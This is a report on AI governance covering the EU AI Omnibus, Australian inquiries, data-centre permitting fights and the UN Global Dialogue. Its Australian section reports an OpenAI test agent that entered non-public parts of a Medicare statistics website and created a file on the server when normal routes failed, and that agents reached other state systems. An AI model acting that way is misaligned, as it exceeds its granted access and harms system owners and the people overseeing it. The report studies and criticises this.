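The Omnibus probably shows EU lawmaking near its fastest, because a deadline put pressure on everyone. If the institutions had failed to agree by 2 August, the high-risk duties would have begun without the standards in place, and few governments or companies wanted that. A proposal for new duties on frontier developers would have no such deadline. If 13 governments opposed it, the existing rules would continue and companies could keep releasing models under them. In an emergency, the Commission's existing powers therefore matter much more than a new law.

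### Whose requests the Omnibus followed

The Commission got the delay it wanted to the high-risk duties, but not the method it proposed for setting the start date. It had proposed that the duties should start once it confirmed that standards and tools were ready, with a delay of up to 16 months, as SCL's *Council of the EU agrees position to streamline rules on AI* (2026) explains. This would have given the Commission considerable control over the date. Parliament accepted a delay but wanted fixed dates, according to Mandarà and Gogni's *Digital Omnibus On AI*.

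Member states' governments added a ban on AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent to their position on the Digital Omnibus, as Digital Policy Alert's *Council adopted general approach on proposal for Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* (2026) records. The EU's data-protection authorities also gave a joint opinion in January, which Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI* (2026) summarises. iason's *EU Council and Parliament Agree to Simplify and Streamline Artificial Intelligence Rules* (2026) lists what the negotiators agreed in May.

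| Subject | Commission's proposal | Other requests | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of high-risk duties | When the Commission confirms that standards are ready | Parliament: fixed dates | 2 December 2027 for some systems, 2 August 2028 for others |
| Sexual images made without consent | No ban | Council: a ban | A ban |
| Use of sensitive personal data to find bias in AI | Wider permission | Data-protection authorities and Parliament: stricter conditions | Only where strictly necessary |
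| Extra time to label AI-generated content | Six months | Data-protection authorities: keep the original date if possible | Three months |

The negotiators also restored a provision the Commission had wanted to drop, which requires companies to register systems they consider exempt from the high-risk rules.

Industry's influence is harder to measure. Critics told Reuters that Europe was giving in to large technology companies, and those companies did gain time. But in February the industry association DIGITALEUROPE had described the wider package as still largely an administrative clean-up and asked for much deeper cuts, in *Digital omnibus* (2026). The fixed dates and the new ban also suggest that governments and Parliament did more than pass on companies' requests.

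None of the changes shown in *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) came from the Committee of the Regions. This working text of 8 May sets out the Commission's proposal, the positions of Parliament and the Council, and the draft agreement in four columns, and marks where passages came from. The committee has no column, and its opinion appears only in the preamble, in the standard line saying that the legislators have had regard to it. The Commission had already included that line, with a blank for the page number, in its proposal of November 2025, more than five months before the committee adopted the opinion.

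The regions may still have had some influence, since a member of Parliament or a government could have taken up one of their ideas informally. Some requests could not have changed the text. An AI fund, for instance, is a matter for the EU's budget. The committee favoured simpler rules, and the Omnibus introduced some, but the Commission had aimed for that from the start.

Governments invited the regions' opinion on a schedule that left them almost no chance to use it. The committee had originally planned to vote in July, according to *Pehr Granfalk appointed rapporteur*, from its centre-right group, EPP-CoR. After the Council's secretariat suggested a deadline of 8 May, the committee brought its vote forward by about two months and met the deadline with a day to spare. The Council had agreed its negotiating position eight weeks earlier.

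The data-protection authorities also have only an advisory role here, but they published their opinion on 21 January. Parliament's proposed amendments, which appeared on 10 February, included stricter conditions on sensitive data, in line with that opinion. Timing was not the authorities' only advantage, since they have legal expertise that legislators need. Even so, advice is far more likely to influence legislators if it arrives before they commit themselves than if it arrives on the last day.

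Even an early opinion from an advisory body would have missed some of the agreement, because negotiators first wrote that part down in the final talks. One passage in the working text appears only in the column for the draft agreement. It would let the Commission limit some of the AI Act's duties for products where other safety laws protect people equally well, which matters to the German state authorities that check such products.

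### Subsidiarity warnings and regional laws

National parliaments can formally object to a proposed EU law on grounds of subsidiarity. They have eight weeks after receiving the proposal to send a reasoned opinion explaining why the EU should leave the matter to lower levels. Each country has two votes, and where its parliament has two chambers, each chamber has one, so Germany's Bundesrat and Bundestag count equally. A national parliament may consult regional parliaments with legislative powers, but these have no votes.

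There are 54 votes in all, and the consequences depend on how many parliaments object:

- With 18 votes (14 for police and criminal-justice matters), the Commission must review the proposal. It can keep, change or withdraw it, but must give reasons. This is known as a yellow card.
- With 28 votes, on laws that Parliament and the Council pass together, the Commission must also justify keeping the proposal. Either 55 per cent of the states in the Council or a majority of votes in Parliament can then reject it. This is known as an orange card.

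National parliaments have issued three yellow cards, in 2012, 2013 and 2016, and none concerned AI. The Commission withdrew only the first of the three proposals the parliaments had objected to. National parliaments have never issued an orange card.

Apparently no national parliament formally objected to the Digital Omnibus on subsidiarity grounds. The European Parliament's resolution on a law normally lists any such objections, called reasoned opinions, but *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (European Parliament, 2026) lists none. The Dutch Senate (2026), which the provincial councils elect, did write to the Council about the Omnibus in March. Its letter also covered the EU's data strategy, which cannot receive a formal subsidiarity objection because it is not a draft law.

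The procedure would be of little help with frontier AI anyway. A national parliament can use it to argue that the EU should do less, but not that the EU should act sooner or protect people better. A parliament that thought the delay to the high-risk rules was dangerous would have had to lobby its own government or the European Parliament. The argument for leaving frontier models to each state is also weak, since a model on sale in Lisbon can help someone attack a hospital in Riga.

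Regions with legislative powers can still regulate some uses of AI. Galicia, in north-western Spain, has had its own AI law since April 2025. On a page from the European People's Party group in the European Committee of the Regions (EPP-CoR), Jesús Gamallo Aller, the Galician official responsible for EU relations, describes rules for the "ethical, safe, auditable and traceable" design and use of AI. Galicia already uses AI to detect cancer and prevent wildfires.

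Galicia's law mainly concerns its own administration, and EU law takes precedence over it. The AI Act prevents member states and regions from adding most restrictions of their own on the development, sale or use of AI systems, with exceptions such as stronger protection for workers. Galicia can refuse to use GPT-6 Astra in its public hospitals, but it cannot stop OpenAI from offering the model to other users in the region. California, by contrast, could pass rules for frontier developers because Congress had not preempted them.

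## Australia's parliamentary inquiry after OpenAI agents entered government websites

The EU can restrict a frontier model that a company offers on the EU market. In June 2026, an OpenAI model that was not on sale anywhere got into an Australian government website during an internal test. Australians had no say over the test, and their parliament could only question OpenAI about it afterwards.

### What the agent reached and when Australia heard

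OpenAI had asked an AI agent to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in parts of Victoria. When the agent could not get the figures in the normal way, it gained access to non-public parts of a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that this internal agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

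The agent saw unpublished aggregate statistics, file names and parts of the website's internal files and settings. It also created a small test file on the server. OpenAI reported no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, personal information or passwords, or had deleted anything. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* supports OpenAI's account on personal information, reporting that the website holds no individual private or financial data.

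| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 June (19 June in Australia) | The agent gains access |
| 12 August at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the incident |
| 1 September | OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, meets Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, and the incident does not come up |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the incident |
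| 24 September (23 September in New York) | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese makes it public |
| 6 October | An OpenAI executive answers questions at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney |

OpenAI's email came 84 days after 18 June. For up to 55 of those days the company had not noticed the incident, and for at least 29 it knew but did not tell Australia. A legal deadline for reporting could have shortened only the second period. Under New York's 72-hour deadline for incident reports, counted from 12 August, Australia would have heard by 15 August. A law could shorten the first period only by making companies watch their agents more closely during tests. OpenAI found this incident only because it was reviewing old test runs after the Hugging Face break-in.

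The government then added to the delay. OpenAI had emailed an address where the public can report security flaws, and staff first saw the message almost 36 hours later. They did not confirm the flaw until 15 September, and the public heard about it nine days later.

### Two inquiries in one parliament

The Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, whose members come from both houses of the federal parliament, held the hearing on 6 October. Seats in the House of Representatives roughly follow population, while each of the six states elects 12 senators regardless of its size. Both houses set up the committee on 20 August (Webb, Newcomb and colleagues, 2026, *From patchwork to playbook*). OpenAI had already recorded the breach by that date, but the public didn't learn of it until five weeks later.

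In *Establishment of a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence*, Hastie, Duniam and Violi (2026) of the opposition welcomed the government's support for the committee, which they called the opposition's initiative. Jo Briskey of the governing Labor party chairs it. A petition on the website of the campaign group GetUp complains that Labor and the opposition Coalition dominate the committee, which leaves less room for smaller parties and independents.

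A separate Senate committee was already looking into AI and data centres. According to Parliament of Australia's *Artificial intelligence and data centres* (2026), the Senate started this inquiry by the Environment and Communications References Committee on 13 May. Greens senator Sarah Hanson-Young chairs the committee.

Press reports sometimes confuse the two committees. Stan (2026), in *Altman and Amodei will skip Australia’s Senate inquiry on AI*, reports that the Senate committee asked Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to appear in Canberra on 1 October. Neither agreed to that date. Both companies objected to the short notice, and Anthropic asked for another date. The joint committee had not asked for either man. Pearlman (2026), in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, writes that Altman declined to appear at the Sydney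 hearing, probably confusing it with the Senate committee's hearing.

### Why a summons hardly reaches a chief executive abroad

Australian parliamentary committees can normally order witnesses to attend and hand over documents, and either house can treat a refusal as contempt. Under the Parliamentary Privileges Act 1987, the maximum penalty is six months in prison for a person or a fine of 25,000 Australian dollars for a company. OpenAI says its review of past incidents costs more than 500,000 US dollars a day, so the maximum fine is less than the cost of one hour of the review.

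The larger problem is that an Australian summons has no legal force in California, and an American court is unlikely to enforce one. A chief executive who ignores a summons risks little unless he later travels to Australia. The committee could summon OpenAI employees who live in Sydney, but they may know very little about a test that colleagues ran in another country, and its records are probably abroad too.

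So OpenAI could choose its witness, and it sent Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, who flew in from the United States. He was senior enough to speak for the company, but Pearlman points out that Altman would have attracted much more coverage.

An earlier Senate committee on AI had the same difficulty with large technology companies. In its November 2024 report, the committee complained of "the disappointing avoidance of this committee's questions", according to TechRepublic's *Australia Views OpenAI, Meta, and Google LLMs as High Risk*. The committee wanted a law classifying general-purpose models as high-risk. The Australian Government (2026) tabled its response on 1 April 2026, about 16 months later.

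### What the hearing obtained

Kwon began with an apology. He told the committee that OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts, and that it had learned to report even partial information. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) also records several facts about the wider problem:

- OpenAI's agents had accessed data on at least five federal and state government websites.
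- The company had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents in which its agents did things nobody intended.
- Kwon agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach if OpenAI had not written to it.

The last admission matters most for Australia because it means the government depended on the company to find out what the company's own system had done. Albanese had already asked investigators to examine why the government's systems missed the intrusion.

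Kwon promised that OpenAI would notify affected organisations immediately in future and would check its agents' tests back to November 2025. He also supported mandatory reporting of such incidents, as did Anthropic. This conceded fairly little, since the government was already considering a reporting duty, but either company will find it harder to oppose one later.

The committee had no good way to check the answers. Aaron Violi, an opposition MP, asked whether OpenAI had used AI to write its email to Services Australia. Kwon did not think so but offered to check. According to Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, Guardian Australia reported days later, citing an unnamed source, that AI had written parts of the email and people had reviewed it. The committee also had to rely on Kwon's word for more serious matters, such as whether OpenAI had found any further incidents in Australia.

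The companies also used the inquiry to lobby. Anthropic asked governments to impose safety obligations on AI developers, but also wanted copyright exemptions so that it could train models in Australia. Google argued that existing laws already covered AI and that separate Australian rules could isolate the country. The Queenslander's *AI giants fly in as safety, copyright debates heat up* (2026) describes these submissions and those of publishers and broadcasters who opposed the exemptions.

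### What followed by December

When Albanese disclosed the breach, he announced a task force to investigate what happened and consider whether anyone had committed a crime. Federal agencies also carried out a rapid review, which produced 18 recommendations. On 10 November the government published and accepted all of them, but it kept the full review secret, apparently for national security reasons.

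The government announced no charges against OpenAI that day. Hacking offences usually require that a person meant to gain access, and OpenAI says nobody did. The review therefore suggested a "failure to prevent" offence for companies whose models do harm that they did not take reasonable steps to stop. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* quotes the home affairs minister, Tony Burke, who wanted to rule out the defence that "someone didn't know the computer was loaded".

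The government also promised a law on frontier AI and a regulator to enforce it. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists what companies would have to do:

- keep security controls in place at every stage of development and deployment;
- identify and manage serious risks;
- let independent evaluators examine their models;
- report incidents to the federal government rapidly;
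- publish their safety and security frameworks and keep up with changes in the rules.

The announcement did not define "rapidly", specify which models the law would cover or give a starting date. At the start of December there was still no bill before parliament, and the government expected to legislate in 2027.

The joint committee had sent Albanese early recommendations on 12 October, six days after the hearing, and the government said its plan was in line with them. The final report came out in late November with 46 recommendations. Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) describes proposals for deadlines on incident reports, a permanent parliamentary committee on AI, and evaluators with "employee-like access" to a developer's systems. None of these proposals is binding on the government.

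It is hard to say how much of this the committee caused. The government took 16 months to answer the 2024 Senate report, yet it announced a new law 47 days after disclosing the breach. Both reports came from parliamentary committees that could not make the government act, so the breach probably explains most of the difference in speed. Policy had also begun to change before the public knew about the breach. Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026) describes a speech by Albanese on 15 July as a significant shift. The hearing may have helped mainly by getting two large developers to publicly accept mandatory reporting.

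Parliament had more success getting documents from its own government than from OpenAI. On 23 November a minister released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages after a request from Fatima Payman, a senator from Western Australia. They revealed that the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office, and that government staff worried OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready.

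The Senate can order ministers to produce documents, and governments find it hard to prevent such orders because they rarely control the chamber. Since 1981, the governing party or coalition has had a Senate majority only from 2005 to 2007 (Centre for Public Integrity, 2025). Ministers can still claim that the public interest requires secrecy, but unlike OpenAI's executives, they sit in parliament and have to explain a refusal there.

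### Publicity and legal penalties

The committee obtained an explanation and passed judgement, which are two of the three parts of accountability. Briskey called the incident "utterly unacceptable" at the hearing. The committee could not impose the third part, consequences, apart from bad publicity and a recommendation that the government legislate.

Bad publicity does hurt these companies in Australia, because they want to build data centres and research labs there, and Anthropic wants a change to copyright law that only parliament can make. Even before the breach became public, more Australians saw AI as a risk (44 per cent) than as an opportunity (17 per cent), according to a JWS Research survey in August. Kwon apologised 12 days after Albanese's disclosure, far sooner than any regulator could have concluded a case. A small country where OpenAI plans no investment would have much less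 to bargain with.

Publicity also depends on somebody finding out about an incident. The company disclosed this one late but voluntarily, and the reaction may discourage other developers from disclosing theirs. The committee's answer was to prevent regulators from using some of the information that companies must report as grounds for penalties. Regulators could still investigate independently and impose penalties based on what they found. This seems a sensible trade-off for incidents that nobody else would notice, provided that companies face much worse consequences for hiding an incident than for reporting it.

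A legal duty would matter most for a developer that cares less about its reputation. The planned rules would cover frontier companies that want to operate in Australia, so the government's main leverage would be access to the Australian market. Because the rules would cover development as well as deployment, OpenAI could not avoid them by arguing that it had not released the model. But a developer that sells nothing in Australia could run a careless test abroad, and its agents could still reach Australian websites.

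Australian officials cannot inspect a laboratory in California on their own authority, even in OpenAI's case. The committee suggested that companies training models abroad could meet the evaluation requirement through the international network of AI safety institutes. Australia would then depend on foreign evaluators and on the access their governments had secured.

### The states

OpenAI's agents also reached systems belonging to two state governments. TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government* names a crime-mapping tool and a fire-history service in New South Wales, and a health reporting system in Victoria. The agents took configuration information and aggregate survey statistics from the Victorian system. OpenAI said the agents had accessed no individual medical or criminal records.

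The state governments had no separate way to take part in the federal response. The joint committee met in the New South Wales parliament building, but the state government had no seat on it. Australian senators, like American ones, answer to voters, not to state governments. Federal agencies carried out the rapid review. State parliaments can hold their own inquiries, but their summonses would have no more force in California than those of the federal parliament.

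The planned reporting duty would not change this, because companies would have to notify only the federal government. If an agent entered a hospital system in Victoria, the state would depend on the developer telling it directly, as OpenAI says it did this time, or on the federal government quickly passing on the information.

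## Local, regional and Indigenous power over AI data centres

Victoria had no formal part in Australia's response when an OpenAI agent got into the state's health reporting system. But OpenAI would need planning permission to build a data centre there, and the authorities could refuse it. Local and regional governments in many countries have this kind of power.

### Why places have more power over buildings than over models

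The main difference is the default. A model's release goes ahead unless somebody stops it, whereas a data centre needs several permits, and if officials do nothing, the company normally has to wait. In the United States the most important decisions are these:

- **Zoning.** A city or county decides what an owner may build on a piece of land. Elected councillors often vote on this, so residents can put pressure on them directly.
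- **Water.** Utilities and state agencies decide how much water a site may take for cooling and how it must handle run-off.
- **Air.** A state or local agency limits pollution from gas turbines and backup generators under the federal Clean Air Act.
- **Grid.** Utilities and grid operators decide when a site may draw power, usually under rules from a state regulator.

These powers have gaps. Texas cities can zone land but counties mostly cannot, so people who live near a rural project depend on the state. Officials reviewing a permit can also consider only what that permit covers. Michelle Taylor, who ran the health department in Shelby County, which includes Memphis, said that an air permit does not mean a project is healthy or in the public interest, only that the application meets "the legal requirement to pollute the environment" (Dries, *Officials seeks public comment on xAI air permit*).

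### How Memphis approved xAI's turbines

Taylor was talking about Colossus, a data centre that Elon Musk's company xAI opened in southwest Memphis in 2024. It ran partly on gas turbines for which xAI had not applied for a permit. According to Fortune (2025), officials said an exemption allowed this for up to 364 days, while the Southern Environmental Law Center, a legal non-profit, said no such exemption existed for turbines. xAI then sought a permit for 15 permanent turbines.

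| Step | Date | What residents could do |
|---|---|---|
| xAI runs temporary turbines without a permit | From 2024 | Complain to officials |
| The health department considers the permit | Spring 2025 | Comment in writing or at a public hearing |
| The department grants the permit | 2 July 2025 | Appeal to the local air pollution board |
| The board hears the appeal | 15 December 2025 | Speak, and ask the board to cancel the permit |
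| A federal court hears a Clean Air Act suit, if anyone brings one | At least 60 days after a formal notice | Ask a judge to stop illegal operation and impose penalties |

Residents could comment and appeal, but only the department, the board or a judge could stop the turbines. The hearing took place after county commissioners passed a resolution requesting it, according to the Memphis Flyer. *Despite community concern, xAI gets air-emissions permit* (Hardiman, 2025) reports that the department received more than 1,000 comments and granted the permit anyway.

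Two weeks later, the civil-rights organisation NAACP (2025) and the local group Young, Gifted & Green appealed. The board took 152 days to hear the appeal. Hundreds of people attended the seven-hour meeting, where the board rejected the appeal six to one, according to the Tri-State Defender. Action News 5's *Shelby Co. Air Pollution Control Board denies appeal over xAI’s turbine use* (2025) gives the board's ground as "mootness", meaning it saw no live dispute left to decide.

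xAI pointed to data that showed no high pollution levels near the surrounding communities, and promised emissions controls that would make the site the cleanest of its kind in the country. Justin Pearson, who sits in the state's lower house, objected that the permit rewarded a company for running dozens of turbines without authorisation for more than a year. His complaint, which WREG reports, identifies the weak point in the process. Residents had a hearing and an appeal, but Colossus was running throughout, so neither gave them even a delay.

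### The power plant across the state line

xAI's second Memphis site, Colossus 2, is in the Whitehaven neighbourhood, but its main power plant is in Southaven, just across the border in Mississippi. SpaceX, which bought xAI in 2026, now calls its AI business SpaceXAI. Gaffney (2026), in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus*, explains that the grid could not supply enough power on the company's schedule, so it brought in portable turbines. The people of south Memphis may breathe the exhaust, but they cannot vote for the Mississippi officials who regulate the plant. The Danes near Barsebäck had the same problem with Sweden.

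Mississippi's environmental regulator held that portable turbines could run for up to a year without air permits. By July 2026 it had counted 69 of them, with a combined capacity of about 1,775 megawatts, roughly the same as one of the state's largest power plants. Neighbours describe a constant drone, and one family told Gaffney that their children cannot sleep and that they doubt they could afford to move.

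In March 2026 the regulator also approved a permanent plant with 41 turbines. The NAACP complained that the approval came only three weeks after the comment period ended, and that the regulator had refused to move a hearing from Election Day. The NAACP appealed against that permit, then sued in federal court over the temporary turbines.

The lawsuit has achieved more than the hearings did. The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* (2026) reports that on 30 October Judge Debra Brown refused to dismiss it and held that the turbines do not count as "mobile sources" exempt from permits. She had not yet decided whether the company broke the law or whether to order the turbines off in the meantime. Mississippi's regulator replied that it was not a party to the case, so the order did not bind it. On 30 November the federal government, which supports the company,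 asked for permission to appeal, according to Setty's *Feds Seek Appeal On Bid To End NAACP's XAI Pollution Suit* (2026).

SpaceXAI has said it will remove all 69 temporary turbines by July 2027 as the larger permanent plant takes over, according to TecnoAndroid's *SpaceXAI, la causa NAACP sulle turbine a gas va avanti* (2026). The company may have made this promise partly because of the lawsuit, but it had already planned the permanent plant. If it meets that date, turbines without permits will have been in Southaven for nearly two years.

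Financial penalties give SpaceXAI little reason to wait for permits. Mississippi also found that the company had started building a new data centre in Southaven without the permits that protect local water, and the company told investors to expect a fine of up to $6.1 million (Broadband Breakfast's *SpaceXAI Started Southaven Data Center Construction Without Water Permits, Mississippi Alleges*). Gaffney cites an estimate that AI data centres can earn $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt. At the lower figure, a 500-megawatt site would earn about $13.7 million a day, more than twice the maximum fine the company expects.

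### The Texas pause on grid connections

Texas used its control of the grid on a much larger scale. By August 2026, companies had asked to connect projects that would need about 474 gigawatts, over five times the state's record peak demand. About 90 per cent of the requests came from data centres. On 3 August Governor Greg Abbott ordered the state's utility regulator and the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, to audit these projects before any could move forward.

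According to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026), each data centre project had to disclose its public subsidies, power supply, water use, owners and measures to protect neighbours. Abbott said he ordered the audit because some data centres had ignored a state survey of their water and power use, The Texas Tribune (2026) reported.

The pause was not a moratorium on building data centres, according to Gibson Dunn's *What Governor Abbott’s Data Center Audit Directive Means for ERCOT* (2026). The table combines ERCOT's rules with exemptions that Linklaters and TechSpot describe.

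| Type of project | Effect of the grid pause |
|---|---|
| New data centre or cryptocurrency mine of 75 megawatts or more | Cannot start drawing grid power until ERCOT has verified the projects |
| New data centre of 25 to 75 megawatts | Can still connect, but ERCOT asks about its effect on the community |
| Other large user, such as a factory | Can still connect |
| Data centre already in operation | None |
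| Data centre outside ERCOT's area, for example in El Paso | None |
| Data centre that supplies all its own power | None |

The delay held up 17 large sites that had completed every other step and had an eventual peak demand of 6.6 gigawatts (ERCOT, 2026). But the audit, which covered 250 to 300 projects, consisted largely of checks that ERCOT had already planned to make later, according to Cobler (2026) in *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data center proposals*. Many of the other requests may never lead to a building. In September ERCOT left 373 projects, with 302 of the requested gigawatts, out of its first group study.

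Residents had no vote in the audit and may learn little from it. A large project that ignored ERCOT's questions about eligibility would lose its place in the study. In the separate review of community impact, ERCOT planned to name the projects that had not answered in a confidential version of its report, but not in the public one.

On 21 September Abbott added a second pause, on environmental permits for data centres. In October campaigners noticed that the state was still approving some construction permits. According to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*, the environmental agency then suspended those permits and shut down its automated filing system. The agency resumed issuing permits on 16 November, although ERCOT had not yet published its findings. FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* reports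 that SpaceX soon received an air permit for a $24 billion data centre.

The grid pause apparently remained in force. The National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* found no public sign by 28 November that ERCOT had lifted it, and regulators were due to discuss the results on 17 December. By then Abbott had lost re-election to Gina Hinojosa, who had called his pause too little, too late. She promised an immediate moratorium until legislators passed stricter rules.

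### Free, prior and informed consent

Indigenous peoples often claim a stronger right than other residents. Under the standard of free, prior and informed consent, a government should seek a people's agreement to a project that affects their land. "Free" rules out pressure, "prior" means before the government approves the project, and "informed" means the people know the likely harms. The agreement has to come from representatives they chose themselves. The United Nations General Assembly adopted this standard in 2007 in its Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples.

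The Sturgeon Lake Cree Nation in northern Alberta objected to an AI project largely because nobody had consulted it. In December 2024 the Canadian investor Kevin O'Leary announced Wonder Valley, a data-centre park that would generate up to 7.5 gigawatts of its own power. In an open letter to Alberta's premier the following month, the nation's chief, Sheldon Sunshine, complained about the lack of consultation and raised concerns about water and the nation's rights under Treaty 8, which covers hunting, fishing and trapping across much of the region.

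Canadian governments have a constitutional duty to consult Indigenous peoples before making a decision that might harm their rights, and sometimes to change the plan in response. The Supreme Court of Canada has held that this duty guarantees a process and not a particular result, so it is not a veto. In practice, though, it can work like a suspensive veto by causing a long delay. In 2018 a federal court cancelled the approval of the Trans Mountain oil pipeline expansion, partly because the government had consulted First Nations poorly. The government consulted them again and reapproved the expansion in 2019, and the new pipeline opened in 2024.

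Whether the UN standard goes further depends on how one reads the declaration's call for states to consult "in order to obtain" consent. Many governments read it as a duty only to seek consent. Indigenous advocates reply that consent means little if a people cannot refuse it. In 2009 James Anaya, then the UN's special rapporteur on Indigenous rights, argued that the declaration gave no general veto, but created a strong presumption against going ahead without consent when a project would affect a people directly and seriously. A 7.5-gigawatt power and computing complex could well have such an effect if it drew heavily on a river the nation uses.

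The declaration is not a treaty, and its force depends on national law. Canada's parliament passed an act in 2021 to implement it federally, but Alberta, which controls most of the permits, had no equivalent act when Sunshine wrote his letter. Indigenous peoples have more power over land they own. A US tribe can usually refuse a data centre on its own reservation, but when a developer chooses a site next door, the tribe may have little more than a right to be consulted.

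### Data centres in the November 2026 elections

Voters limited data centres almost everywhere they had the chance in November 2026. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) counts 41 ballot measures, of which 40 passed. They included a 180-day moratorium in Maine and an outright ban on construction in Ohio. The count is slightly too high because it includes a Kansas measure against a type of battery storage. Such measures tend to reach the ballot where opposition is already strong, so the pass rate doesn't show how American communities in general would vote.

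The exit polls cover a wider public. Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* reports that in NBC's poll, 23 per cent of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33 per cent called them a "major" factor. Seventy-six per cent would oppose a new one in their community. Lau and colleagues describe the same poll as covering both AI and data centres, so the combined 56 per cent may include people who care more about chatbots and jobs than about data centres. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also found that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most important one. Most Republicans opposed having a data centre nearby but still voted Republican.

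### The argument from national need

Developers and the federal government argue that the country needs these sites even if their neighbours don't want them. In June the Justice Department asked the court in Mississippi to dismiss the NAACP's suit, arguing that shutting down Colossus 2's power supply would threaten AI innovation and national security. A senior Pentagon official swore that Grok was one of only four proprietary frontier models able to support national-security work.

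The argument has some force, because the benefits of a data centre spread across the country while the noise and exhaust stay in one place, so every town has a reason to want it somewhere else. If every town had a veto, the country might fail to build something that most of its people wanted. Under the all-affected principle, people elsewhere in the country also have some claim to be heard, because a national loss of computing power would affect them too.

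The NAACP replies that it is asking the company to get the permits the law requires. The permit requirement does not forbid a power plant, and SpaceXAI obtained a permit for its 41 permanent turbines. National need might justify building the plant quickly, but it doesn't justify leaving the people of Southaven without the pollution controls that a permit brings. The Pentagon is also a customer, with a contract worth up to $200 million, and by its own count has three other models to choose from. Judge Brown let the government join the case in October but held that it could not end a citizens' lawsuit by itself.

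If the whole country benefits from a data centre, it could pay the neighbours more. IHRB recommends community benefit agreements, contracts in which a developer makes enforceable promises about pollution, local jobs or infrastructure. It concedes that these work best where a community already has bargaining power. In Southaven, residents who cannot afford to move would be negotiating with a company that raised $75 billion on the stock market in June.

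### Whether control over sites gives control over AI

Frontier developers need enormous amounts of computing power, so communities that can withhold land or electricity might seem to have power over frontier AI. They can certainly delay it and win conditions. The 17 finished projects that Texas held back would eventually use nearly four times the capacity of the Southaven plant. In June, Abbott had ordered that data centres, rather than households, pay for all the electric infrastructure the centres need, according to DLA Piper's *Texas data center directive pauses ERCOT grid-connection progress pending audit* (2026).

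This power over data centres does not extend to model releases. OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra one month after the Texas pause started, and the pause had no visible effect on the release. A company can run a finished model in existing data centres. The information Texas demanded did not cover which models a site would train or their safeguards. A town could try to add a condition about models or safeguards to a zoning permit, but the company would have a good chance of overturning it in court because zoning law governs land use.

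Developers can also go elsewhere. Latitude Media expected the Texas pause to push projects towards private power plants, since it stopped only grid connections. Those plants need air permits, so the second pause partly closed this route, but only for eight weeks. SpaceXAI's plant in Southaven is a less clear example of relocation. In July 2025, the month opponents in Memphis filed their appeal, Mississippi told the company that its turbines needed no permit, but the company also needed more power than the local grid could deliver. Some firms may look abroad, though President Trump threatened after the elections to penalise American companies that build data centres overseas.

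Developers have a limited ability to move elsewhere. Buyers can wait more than five years for some large gas turbines, and if 76 per cent of voters really would oppose a data centre nearby, willing hosts may become scarce. Refusals in hundreds of places at once could slow the whole industry. But a single developer needs only a few places to agree, and a poor county with high unemployment has good reason to do so.

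Host communities and the people whom a model might harm also want different things. Of the 1,000 Americans in the August survey that Talking Points Memo describes, 65 per cent opposed data centres in their communities. In their own words, 28 per cent of respondents raised the environment, 15 per cent their quality of life and 10 per cent utility bills. Only 13 per cent expressed a broad distrust of AI or its industry. The two concerns overlap, since CBS found that people who think AI does more harm than good are more likely to oppose a data centre nearby. But a developer could satisfy most of the objections with quieter turbines, recycled cooling water and lower bills, and still train a model that helps someone attack a hospital in another country.

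## The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance and its scientific panel

People who live near a data centre can sometimes delay it, but they have almost no influence over the models it runs. In July 2026 the United Nations held the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, which gave every country a place to discuss those models. The Dialogue is an annual meeting of governments, companies and other organisations and has no power to make rules. A separate panel of 40 experts reports to it on AI's opportunities and risks.

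### What resolution 79/325 set up

In September 2024 the UN General Assembly, where each of the 193 member states has one vote, decided to create both bodies as part of the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital technology. It set them up on 26 August 2025 through resolution 79/325, which it adopted without a vote. The resolution's text, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), lists seven topics for the Dialogue, which the organisers of the first session grouped into four discussions:

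- the social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical effects of AI;
- help for countries that lack computing power or skills, together with open-source software, open data and open models;
- safe, secure and trustworthy AI, and how well different countries' rules fit together;
- human rights, transparency, accountability and human oversight.

The release of a frontier model would fit best under the third heading. The resolution excludes military AI, so governments could discuss whether GPT-6 Astra might help criminals attack a hospital, but not whether an army should use the model.

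The president of the General Assembly appoints two co-chairs for each Dialogue. Under the resolution, one must come from a developing country and the other from a developed one. The first co-chairs were the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar. Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* interprets the choice of two small countries as an attempt to shift attention from the Western states that usually dominate such forums. The co-chairs choose the main topics, run a meeting of up to two days and write a summary of it.

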